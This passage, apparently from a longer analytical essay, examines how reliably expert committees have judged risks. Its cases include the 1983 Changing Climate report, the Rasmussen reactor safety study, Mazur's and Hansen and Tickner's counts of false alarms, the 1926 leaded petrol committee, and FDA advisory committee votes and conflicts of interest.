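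Several of its forecasts were good. The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe expected carbon dioxide to reach 600 parts per million, roughly double the pre-industrial level, around 2070, which is far closer to the present course than JASON's 2035. Roger Revelle, an oceanographer, forecast that sea level would rise about 70 centimetres in a century, more than the IPCC's central estimates in 2007. But the chapter on the carbon cycle wrongly described forests and soils as releasing more carbon than they absorbed.

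The clearest error concerned climate sensitivity. The committee kept Charney's range but judged warming at the lower end more probable. It relied on a sub-panel led by Gunter Weller, which had reasoned that the warming so far was too small to fit a high sensitivity, provided that the pre-industrial carbon dioxide concentration was well below 300 parts per million and no other influence had intervened. The concentration was below 300, but other influences had intervened, including the cooling effect of haze. The summary also gave these conditions less weight than the chapter did. The IPCC now considers a sensitivity below 2.5°C unlikely.

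Nierenberg described the conclusions of *Changing Climate* as calling for "concern, but not panic". The committee recommended more research and no early change in energy policy. Two days earlier, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published a far more alarming report, which forecast more than 5°C of warming by 2100. That forecast now looks much too high. The Reagan administration used *Changing Climate* to dismiss the EPA report. The EPA's policy advice was similar, however, because its analysts thought that even a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000, which they considered infeasible, would still leave 3.5°C of warming in 2100.

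### Was it capture?

In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused Nierenberg of distorting his committee's findings. They argued that by 1980 scientists were coming to agree on the need to limit carbon dioxide. They also argued that Nierenberg, a political conservative who had served on Reagan's transition team, wrote a summary that played down the physical scientists' worries and promoted the economists' view that people would adapt.

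Nierenberg and colleagues replied two years later with material from the archives. Their lead author, Nicolas Nierenberg, is the chairman's son, and his co-authors are the chairman's daughter and son-in-law, so they had an obvious stake in the answer. Their documents are worth more than their conclusions, and on several points the documents are on their side:

- The Climate Research Board picked Nierenberg while Jimmy Carter was president, before Reagan's election.
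- The economists were there because Congress had asked about economic effects.
- A staff member, Jesse Ausubel, wrote the synthesis, with some editing by Nierenberg.
- The judgment about low sensitivity came from Weller's panel.
- Of more than twenty reviewers, only two thought the balance wrong, and they disagreed about the direction. One wanted a stronger rebuttal of extreme forecasts. The other, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that the message was "let's cool it" and wanted the committee to promote nuclear power.

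They also show that the supposed consensus for action was weak. JASON itself wrote in 1979 that it was too early for far-reaching measures.

Other parts of the defence are weaker. According to the preface, all members endorsed the synthesis and no major dissents emerged, but a lack of dissent from a joint text is poor evidence of what each member thought, as Ford's show of hands on swine flu illustrated. John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, recalled in 2007 that people of that calibre "are not easily cowed", but he was speaking 24 years later and had helped to produce the report. The archive lacks the draft that the reviewers saw and the committee's reply to them, so nobody can trace how the wording changed.

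In 1984 Nierenberg helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which later became a leading opponent of limits on emissions. This makes the accusation easier to believe, but reading his later politics back into the report is hindsight. The pressure to reassure came from Democrats as well as Republicans. In April 1980 Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, called a draft government warning about carbon dioxide "a serious disservice to the public".

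A third possible explanation is that the chairman habitually tried to sound moderate, so he summarised sound chapters in a soothing tone and believed he was being neutral. Henderson's *Raising the Alarm* (2014) describes a group of leading American scientists who, from around 1970, tried to occupy a middle ground between environmentalists' predictions of doom and their opponents. Physics Today's *Between complacency and panic* traces the appeal of the language of moderation to civil defence officials in the 1950s, who were trying to manage public fear of nuclear war. A habit of moderation fits the evidence better than capture does. The documents do not rule out capture, but the accusers have not shown that anyone's interest changed a finding.

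### Do assessments understate?

In 2013 Oreskes, Keynyn Brysse and two others argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and expect more criticism for a warning that proves exaggerated than for one that proves too mild. Their examples included Arctic sea ice, which had shrunk faster than most models projected. A later book by Michael Oppenheimer, Oreskes and others examined assessments of acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. It added that panels want to speak with one voice, so they may leave out a number when members cannot agree on it.

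The IPCC's 2007 report is the standard case of a calculation that treated an unmeasured effect as zero. Its projected sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century excluded any future speeding-up of the flow of ice into the sea, because the panel could not agree on how to estimate it. The panel said so in the report, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the upper limit. The ozone panels had similarly left reactions on particles out of their calculations.

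The tendency to understate is real in these examples, but it is not universal. In 1990 the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing. The actual rate has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten matched, and 14 did after correction for actual emissions. Understatement seems to be worst for ice and other processes that can change abruptly, and much less of a problem for average temperature. The researchers who found the bias also chose the cases, and one of them had made the accusation against Nierenberg, so a count of every numerical forecast in the IPCC's reports would be more convincing.

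### One meltdown in 20,000 years

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's safety advisers, as wondering, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people on the study for three years. They were more a research team than a committee, but officials used their result as they would a committee's judgment.

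No American commercial reactor of the type Rasmussen's team studied had melted down in some 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), so the team calculated the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of the failures that could lead to one. For example, if a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the two failures are independent, the core melts by this route once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team traced thousands of such routes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimates the total at one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. Its summary compared the chance of an accident at one of 100 reactors killing 1,000 people with the chance of a meteorite doing so.

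The commission's own staff approved of the study. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing told Rasmussen that they were in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low. Outside critics were much harsher, and in 1977 the regulator appointed a group of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. The group deliberately included past critics and defenders.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method and recommended using it more. But they found that the error bounds were "greatly understated", and they could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The original team had raised it by adopting the regulator's habit of pessimistic assumptions and giving operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. Other faults lowered it, above all the poor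 treatment of single causes that disable several systems at once. In the example above, if one pipe break in ten came from an earthquake that also wrecked the emergency cooling, such earthquakes would cause a melt about once in 10,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the simple multiplication suggests.

They also objected to the summary, which most politicians and journalists read instead of the full study. They said it conveyed too little of the uncertainty and gave early deaths more prominence than later cancers and contaminated land. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme, Lewis agreed that Rasmussen's findings might be right but said nobody could measure whether they were. The nuclear industry took a more reassuring view. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the electricity companies'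 research institute, judged that Rasmussen's average was probably 12 times too high, but agreed that his error bars were too small, by a factor of 13.

The commissioners discussed Lewis's findings in public that December (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff*, 1978) and withdrew their endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a pump stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water, and reduced the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped, which fitted Rasmussen's judgment that most core melts would do the public little harm.

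The accident also followed one of the paths that his team had singled out. The team had concluded that routine disturbances, small leaks and human error were important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis's group had complained that the regulator's priorities did not adequately reflect this. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore its most useful part, and the regulator had been slow to act on it.

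The 1979 accident was fair evidence against Rasmussen's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but it was far from proof, because a single event is a weak test. Lewis's group counted some 300 reactor-years of experience with large reactors in 1978, so the total by the time of the accident was perhaps 350. At Rasmussen's rate, the expected number of melts was 350/20,000, or 0.0175, and the chance of exactly one was under 2 per cent. If the true rate was ten times higher, one in 2,000, the chance was about 15 per cent, roughly eight times as high.

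American reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, still with one such melt. The chance of exactly one is λe^(−λ), where λ is the expected number:

- At one in 20,000, λ is 0.25 and the chance is 19 per cent.
- At one in 2,000, λ is 2.5 and the chance is 21 per cent.

The record fits both figures about equally well, although one is ten times the other. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 900 to one in 200,000, far wider than the range that Lewis's group had called too narrow. Even this calculation overstates how much the data can show, because it assumes a constant rate, whereas the industry improved its training and equipment after 1979.

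Worldwide experience provides more data, but using it requires deciding what to count. Reactors everywhere have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, so Rasmussen's rate implies about one melt. Five large power reactors have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The chance of five or more at that rate is about 0.4 per cent. But one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives a total of three, and the chance of three or more is 8 per cent. Chernobyl's reactor was of a Soviet design that Rasmussen never studied, and excluding it leaves two accidents, which would not be surprising at his rate. Fukushima is still a problem for his study, because a single wave knocked out the power supplies on which several layers of protection depended, and Lewis's group thought the study had handled that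 kind of shared failure badly.

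## Counting warnings: how many alarms about technology proved true

Two studies looked at many warnings together instead of single cases. In 2004 the sociologist Allan Mazur asked how many public alarms of an earlier generation had proved true. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, asked how many of the rules that critics call needless were in fact needless.

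### Thirty-one controversies

Mazur used 31 of the more than 40 case studies of public controversies over technology that Edward Lawless had published in 1977. The 31 cases date from 1948 to 1971. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in the magazine Resources, he chose old cases because research since Lawless wrote had changed the verdict on many of them. He judged each warning true or false on the later evidence, recorded how it had first reached the public, and looked for early clues that could have separated the true warnings from the false ones.

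He judged 18 warnings true and 13 false. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often true when they appeared alone than when they appeared amid other health scares. Neither the amount of news coverage nor hype by journalists or their sources made a warning more or less likely to be true. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides, fits neither pattern. Carson wrote as a journalist and a citizen, soon after a false alarm over cranberries and a true one over the drug thalidomide, yet she was right that DDT harmed wildlife.

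The 31 cases aren't a random sample, because Lawless collected alarms that had become public controversies. His list therefore leaves out quiet warnings that everyone ignored. If the sample were random, the share of true warnings would be 58 per cent, give or take 17 points. According to a review in the library journal *Choice*, which Routledge quotes on its page for the book, nobody has made a comparable study of unheeded warnings that later proved true. Mazur's figure therefore corresponds to only one row of the table of a hundred suspected hazards, the share of alarms that were true, which was half in that example. It doesn't measure how many dangers nobody raised an alarm about.

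The idea that warnings from scientific institutions are more likely to be true is plausible, but the evidence for it is somewhat circular. Mazur had to judge the warnings by later scientific opinion, which comes from the same institutions. There are also so few cases that regrading one or two could noticeably change the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 of 15 warnings from research institutions were true, against 6 of 16 from officials and campaigners. Regrading two of the second group's false alarms as true would raise its success rate from 38 to 50 per cent.

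Hansen and Tickner reassessed seven of Mazur's cases and accepted none as a needless rule. They rejected two only because no regulator had acted, so they may have agreed with him about the hazard. But they graded mercury in fish and the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as real risks. They have the better case on mercury, since health agencies still advise pregnant women to avoid some large fish, but Mazur has the better case on monosodium glutamate, which American regulators class as generally safe. Even if both were real risks, his count of true warnings would rise only to 20 of 31, so the overall share is more reliable than the clues.

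### Eighty-eight complaints about regulation

The European Environment Agency published the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* in 2001. All 14 of its case studies, which included asbestos and the ozone layer, concerned dangers that governments had been slow to act on. According to Hansen and Tickner, the editors had asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. The agency acknowledged that the second volume, published in 2013, was partly meant to fill this gap. Hansen and Tickner's chapter in that volume builds on a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

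They defined a regulatory false positive as a case in which a regulator took measures against a suspected risk, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took this phrase from a scale the IPCC had used, on which it means 67 to 95 per cent.

To find candidates, they searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 alleged cases. They checked each against reviews by international panels, then by national bodies if there were no recent international ones, and finally against journal articles. Their list divides as follows:

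| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, radon in houses |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones, the sweetener cyclamate |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Real risk of another kind | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, corn blight |

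The four false positives have little in common. One is the swine flu programme of 1976. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that the mechanism does not seem to apply to people. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in case a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, ruined another harvest. The fungus came back but did much less damage, probably because of the weather.

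Regulators were slow to accept evidence that food irradiation, which kills germs and insects with radiation, is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no further uses until the 1980s. By then the World Health Organization had reviewed the evidence and found the food safe at the usual doses.

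Hansen and Tickner concluded from these results that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that regulators missed, and that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution.

### What four out of 88 can show

That conclusion doesn't follow from the count, because the 88 cases are examples that critics of regulation chose to complain about, most of them taken from a few books. The list leaves out rules that nobody disputes and needless rules that no critic noticed. The agency's editors also hand-picked the missed dangers used for comparison, so neither collection shows how often such errors occur. Hansen and Tickner did establish the more modest but useful point that many of the critics' favourite examples were bad ones. For instance, the list included acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer, which were both real.

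Recombinant DNA is not among the 88 cases, although the NIH's rules for ordinary gene cloning in E. coli K-12 would have been one of the best candidates. Hansen and Tickner seem to have missed it because their main sources dealt mostly with chemicals, food and medicines, though they might have argued that conditions on research grants are not regulation.

Calling a risk absent also required much stronger evidence than calling it real. A case counted as real if there was a hazard and people were exposed to it, but as a false positive only if the evidence of safety was strong and widely accepted. Such evidence is rare, since almost any study can miss a small effect. Hansen and Tickner point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. This standard avoids mistaking a lack of evidence for evidence of safety, but it leaves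 many harmless things in the undecided category, where they do not count against precaution.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected to the other half of the scheme, arguing in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the researchers had called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they had treated assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. Regulators choose such assumptions to be on the safe side, so the assumptions don't prove that the danger exists. Cox is right about this, and the grading of monosodium glutamate suggests that the problem went beyond his examples. His criticism shows that the researchers' count of real risks may be too high, but not by how much.

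Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the whole list so that they could try. Some of the undecided cases can now be settled, and they go both ways:

- Hansen and Tickner listed mad cow disease and its human form as undecided, though dozens of people had died of it by the time of their original study. It should have been among the real risks.
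- The United States banned cyclamate in 1969 after tests on rats. A National Academies panel concluded in 1985 that the evidence did not show that cyclamate causes cancer by itself, and the European Union allows it. This was probably a fifth false positive.
- For mobile phones, the evidence in the chapter runs to about 2011. A review that the World Health Organization commissioned, published in 2024, found that phones probably do not raise the risk of brain cancer, even after ten years or more of use. Some experiments on rats have found tumours, so the question isn't entirely closed.

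In the mobile phone case the agency was not a neutral judge. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, another chapter of the 2013 volume, that the agency had issued early warnings about phones and head cancers in 2007, 2009 and 2011. David Gee, who started the *Late lessons* project at the agency, also co-wrote the volume's chapter on phones, and Hansen was one of the volume's editors. The first volume had already argued for wider use of precaution. None of this shows that anyone distorted the results, and the original study came out in an independent journal. The critics had commitments too, and some worked for think tanks that oppose regulation. Still, the grading left a lot of room for judgment, and the people doing it were on one side of the argument.

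The share of false positives could therefore vary widely, depending on how the undecided third of cases turns out. On the extreme assumption that every undecided case except mad cow disease proved harmless, and that regulators had acted on all of them, the false positives would number 35 of 88, or 40 per cent.

The definition excluded alarms that did damage without leading to regulation. Some British parents avoided the MMR vaccine because they mistakenly feared it caused autism. Lawsuits drove the morning-sickness drug Bendectin off the American market in 1983, although regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again thirty years later. Hansen and Tickner were studying regulation, so it was consistent to leave these cases out, but they were still false alarms.

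The other is the rule that addresses a real risk but is too strict. Asbestos in schools counts as a real risk on the list because asbestos causes cancer. But many critics objected to the cost of removing it from buildings where the air contained very little, and the US Environmental Protection Agency itself advised in 1990 that removal was often not a school's best choice. A rule that costs 50 and prevents an average loss of 1 is badly overcautious by the cost-loss rule, yet Hansen and Tickner would count it as a response to a real risk. They left out the question of excess because they considered it too subjective to settle. That is a fair reason, but it means they counted false alarms and did not measure overcaution, which is what most opponents of precaution worry about.

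### Where the committees are

Both studies grade warnings or rules, and committees only indirectly. Mazur recorded who first raised an alarm, often a single researcher or an official. Hansen and Tickner graded what regulators did against the reports of expert panels, so a panel that was wrong would have produced a wrong grade without anyone noticing.

Expert committees contributed to some of the four false positives. They supported the swine flu programme. In 1978 a National Academies panel judged saccharin a potential, though weak, cause of cancer in people, which was a false alarm but a reasonable reading of the rat studies. The committees that reviewed food irradiation from the early 1980s on were right, and regulators and wary shoppers caused the delay. Reviewers of the MMR vaccine were also right to reject the link with autism. A count of needless rules leaves out correct reassurances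 like these. It also leaves out false reassurances, one of the most harmful of which concerned petrol.

### Seven months on leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In one week of October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive died of poisoning, some after violent hallucinations. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol, and the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference for May 1925.

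Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, so the dispute was about small doses. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost everywhere before anyone noticed. The manufacturers replied that nobody had shown any harm to the public and that they had no substitute. *ETHYL*, a history of the affair (Kovarik, 2005), shows that the claim about substitutes was false. General Motors had studied blends of petrol and alcohol since 1916, and two dozen countries used them routinely, according to a government report printed a week before the conference. The conference had been expected to last several days and to hear about alternatives, but it decided that these were outside its scope and ended after one day.

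The manufacturers suspended sales of leaded petrol while a committee of six medical experts, all from leading universities, considered whether it endangered the public, but not whether the country needed it. The committee began work in June 1925 and reported in January 1926. Its main evidence was a study of 252 drivers, garage workers and others in two Ohio cities. Some had damaged red blood cells, but none showed the obvious signs of lead poisoning. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban at that time, provided that regulations controlled the petrol's distribution and use.

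The study was far too small and too short to answer that question. Even if all 252 people had been exposed and none had fallen ill, the true rate of poisoning could have been as high as 1.2 per cent by the rule of three. The United States had about 20 million motor vehicles, so a rate of one driver in a hundred would have meant about 200,000 people poisoned. The study also could not detect slow harm, because the petrol had been on sale for less than three years, and it included no children, who are the most sensitive to lead.

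One member, Reid Hunt of Harvard, tentatively estimated that traffic would add about 0.02 micrograms of lead to each cubic metre of air. He relied on a test by the manufacturers in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. An engine can't store lead indefinitely, so this was true only at first. When the Public Health Service measured the air of three cities in the early 1960s, it found at least 70 times as much lead as Hunt had estimated. Traffic had grown enormously by then, but Henderson had predicted that growth.

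The committee's members knew that their evidence was thin. They wrote that wider use might create very different conditions, that longer exposure might reveal chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". It lapsed at once, the Public Health Service did not carry out the long-term studies they wanted, and for about 40 years the industry paid for nearly all the research. The committee's report also left out a recommendation from one member, C. E. A. Winslow of Yale, to keep looking for less poisonous additives. In 1926 the Public Health Service proposed a limit on the amount of lead, which the company accepted, and no regulations followed. Ten years later, the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol and described it as entirely safe.

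By the mid-1970s American cars were releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. *Lead in petrol* (1990), an article in a World Health Organization journal, reports that this raised the average level of lead in people's blood, which then fell from 1976, closely tracking the decline in the use of leaded petrol. Scientists now know that lead damages children's brains at levels that cause no visible symptoms, and have found no safe threshold.

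This was a false reassurance, although a carefully worded one. There is little evidence that the members were captured by the industry in the ordinary sense. Kovarik thinks that some were predisposed towards it, but the clearer problem is that they relied on the manufacturers for a crucial measurement and for the belief that there was no substitute. Nobody in 1926 could have measured the effects on children's intelligence, but a committee that knew lead was a cumulative poison, and that alcohol blends worked, could have judged that little would be lost by waiting. Officials then kept the conclusion but forgot its conditions, as they did with Southwood's report on mad cow disease.

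Mazur's clue about recognised institutions would not have settled this case, because experts at eminent universities gave both answers. Henderson and Winslow were both at Yale. Harvard employed both Hunt and Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, who opposed leaded petrol.

This case is more favorable to Hansen and Tickner. Their strict standard for calling a regulation needless would have correctly classed New York's ban as undecided in 1926, because the panel of distinguished doctors had doubts of its own. A looser standard would have made the ban an obvious example of needless regulation, with the panel's report cited as proof.

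## Counting votes: regulatory committees, conflicts of interest and whether advice is followed

Mazur counted 31 warnings, and Hansen and Tickner counted 88 complaints. The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have left a far larger record because they vote in public. At a typical meeting, the company that wants to sell a drug presents its trials, the FDA's reviewers criticise them, patients and other members of the public speak, and the committee votes on questions the FDA has written. A 12 to 8 vote makes the committee's disagreement public, whereas SAGE gave ministers a single agreed text.

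The FDA began consulting outside experts in the 1960s, when it had too few of its own to judge whether drugs worked, according to *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023). It now has about 30 advisory committees. With few exceptions, the agency decides when to convene a committee, what to ask it and whether to follow the advice, and it doesn't routinely explain any of these choices.

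### How often the FDA follows the vote

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 advisory committee meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with the FDA's actions up to the end of November 2022. The agency had followed the committee's advice in 262 of them, or 88 per cent.

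Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Among 207 votes on new drugs, the committees favoured 147 and the FDA eventually approved 162. An agency that approved the same number of drugs without looking at the votes would have matched the committees about 62 per cent of the time. The FDA matched them 88 per cent of the time, so votes and decisions are clearly linked.

The FDA seems to listen less when the advice is negative. It approved 97 per cent of the new drugs that a committee supported but refused only 67 per cent of those that a committee opposed. Much of this difference is a matter of time:

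| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
| Committee against, FDA had not approved | 58 of 66 | 40 of 60 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 | 5 of 25 |

(The later column leaves out eight votes that a second vote replaced.) A company whose drug fails can run another trial and apply again. Among drugs that the FDA approved, the median wait was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one.

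The table shows that whether the FDA appears stricter or more lenient than its committees depends on how long after the vote its decisions are counted. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, including some on medical devices. The FDA departed from the advice in 22 per cent of cases, and in three-quarters of those it was stricter than the committee. Daval and colleagues found the FDA more lenient than its committees. But Zhang and colleagues followed each vote for only a year, and at that point the FDA was also stricter in 22 of the 30 disagreements that Daval and colleagues had recorded.

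The FDA's habit of not asking committees to vote again is harder to defend. Only eight drugs went back for a second vote. Six had received a negative vote the first time, and all six received a positive one the second time. Advisers evidently change their minds when they see new data, yet when the FDA approved a drug after a negative vote, it usually did so without showing the committee what had changed. It also approved two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, without waiting for the trial results that advisers had wanted to see first.

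### Agreement is not accuracy

These percentages measure how often decisions matched the committees' advice, not whether the advice was right. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may correctly guess what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise the committee to get the answer it wants. Agreement would also be high if the advisers and the agency were misled by the same trial.

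Checking whether the committees' votes were right requires later evidence about each drug, and nobody seems to have gathered it for all of the votes. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. In 2021 a committee voted to let the cancer drug atezolizumab keep two provisional approvals, but the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw them anyway. The follow-up trial for one of the two, in bladder cancer, did not show that patients lived longer, which supports the FDA's decision. The same year, the agency approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although no committee member had voted for it. Doctors largely refused to prescribe it, and in 2024 the manufacturer abandoned both the drug and the trial that would have shown whether it worked. The advisers had good reasons for their doubts, but without that trial nobody can confirm them.

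The agreement rate covers only decisions that went to a committee, so it can also stay stable while the agency holds fewer meetings. The FDA held 50 of these meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55 per cent in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021. Meetings are expensive to prepare, and the FDA may now save them for difficult cases. The pandemic is a poor explanation for the decline, since committees can meet online.

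### Votes and money

Before each meeting, members declare their investments, grants and consulting work to the FDA. If a member has a conflict of interest, the agency either excludes that person or grants a waiver because it needs the expertise. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) compared the votes of members with and without declared interests, using 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast between 1997 and 2011.

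She reports the differences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A member who has a 60 per cent chance of voting for a drug has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio is the number by which some characteristic multiplies those odds, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The figures below assume that a member without ties has a 60 per cent chance of voting the company's way:

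| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 | 63% |
| To the company only | 1.49 | 69% |
| On an advisory board for the company only | 4.97 | 88% |

If ties only to the company made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the third row would appear by chance about three times in a hundred. For the second row, the figure is 48 times in a hundred.

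Pham-Kanter concludes that exclusive ties produce a bias and that mixed ties do not. The claim about exclusive ties is better supported. Her p-values imply 95 per cent ranges for the odds ratio of roughly 1.0 to 2.1 for exclusive ties and 0.8 to 1.7 for mixed ones. These overlap so much that mixed ties could easily have the same effect. The range for advisory board members is about 1.6 to 15, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is not.

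The votes also can't show that money changed anyone's mind. Companies invite doctors who already think well of their products, and who might have voted the same way without being paid. Even if bias explains the whole difference, one board member on a panel of twelve adds only about a quarter of a vote to the expected total, which matters when the panel is almost evenly split.

In February 2005, advisers voted 17 to 15 that Merck's painkiller Vioxx could return to the market. Merck had withdrawn the drug the year before. It raised the risk of heart attacks and caused an estimated 38,000 deaths. The *New York Times* reported that ten of the advisers had ties to makers of this type of painkiller, and that nine of the ten had voted for Vioxx. Without those ten, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against. The vote did no damage because Merck never brought the drug back, but it is the clearest case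 in which members with conflicts of interest decided a result.

### Excluding the conflicted

In 2007 Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant. Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found that members' average expertise then fell sharply and that members became more likely to vote for approval, presumably the opposite of what Congress intended. Expertise predicted votes better than conflicts did. Under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, conflicted members were slightly more likely to favour approval, but under a broader definition they were less likely to.

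A plausible reason is that companies want to consult the people who know most about a disease, and those people are also the quickest to spot a weak trial. But the comparison is between earlier and later years, so a change in the drugs under review could explain some of the rise. The comparison also doesn't show that the extra votes for approval were mistaken. Congress removed the cap in 2012.

Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on how members' financial ties relate to their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at meetings, where those with financial ties had between 3 and 6.1 times the odds of speaking in favour of the product. If half of the speakers without ties were favourable, 75 to 86 per cent of those with ties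 would be. Some of this difference is due to selection, because a company that pays for patients' travel will choose patients whom its drug has helped. Zhang and colleagues found no link between public speakers' statements and whether the FDA disagreed with its committee, but they did not test whether the speeches swayed the committee.

Patients and consumers also have representatives on the committees. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that 38 per cent of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022 included a representative who was active in an advocacy group that received drug company funding. At 11 per cent of meetings, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently.

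Declared conflicts among members now appear uncommon. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined 17 meetings on painkillers between 2018 and 2025. Of 496 invitations to members, 15 ended with the member being excluded or withdrawing because of a conflict, and one with a waiver for a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing firms. But FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members disclose and don't check it against other sources. In 2019 the agency withdrew its public explanation of how it judges financial conflicts, and it has not replaced it, though a 2012 law requires one. The health department accepted GAO's recommendations to publish the rules.

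### Undisclosed interests on a crops panel

National Academies panels do not normally publish votes, so their critics count members' ties to companies instead. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, applying its five-year rule, found that at least 56 of 320 members of 21 panels had relevant company ties. Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, reports that one of the investigators acknowledged finding no evidence that these ties had altered any conclusion. He asked whether the ties made panels less bold. That is a reasonable question but very hard to test.

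The best-documented dispute concerns a 2016 report on genetically engineered crops, whose panel said it had identified no conflicts among its 20 members. *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies’ genetically engineered crop study* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2017) found that six members had relevant financial interests, all of which favoured the technology. Five had received research money from companies, and five held or had applied for patents. The critics had commitments too. Krimsky is the historian who criticised the Asilomar conference, and Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against engineered crops.

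The National Academies (2017) replied that every member had complied with its conflict-of-interest policy and called the criticism unfair. Both accounts could be accurate, because they used different rules. The Academies considered current interests and ignored investments under $10,000, whereas Krimsky and Schwab counted interests from the previous three years and set no minimum. But Krimsky and Schwab also found that five of the six had patents or company funding while the panel was at work, which appears to meet the Academies' own definition, so the critics have the better case on disclosure.

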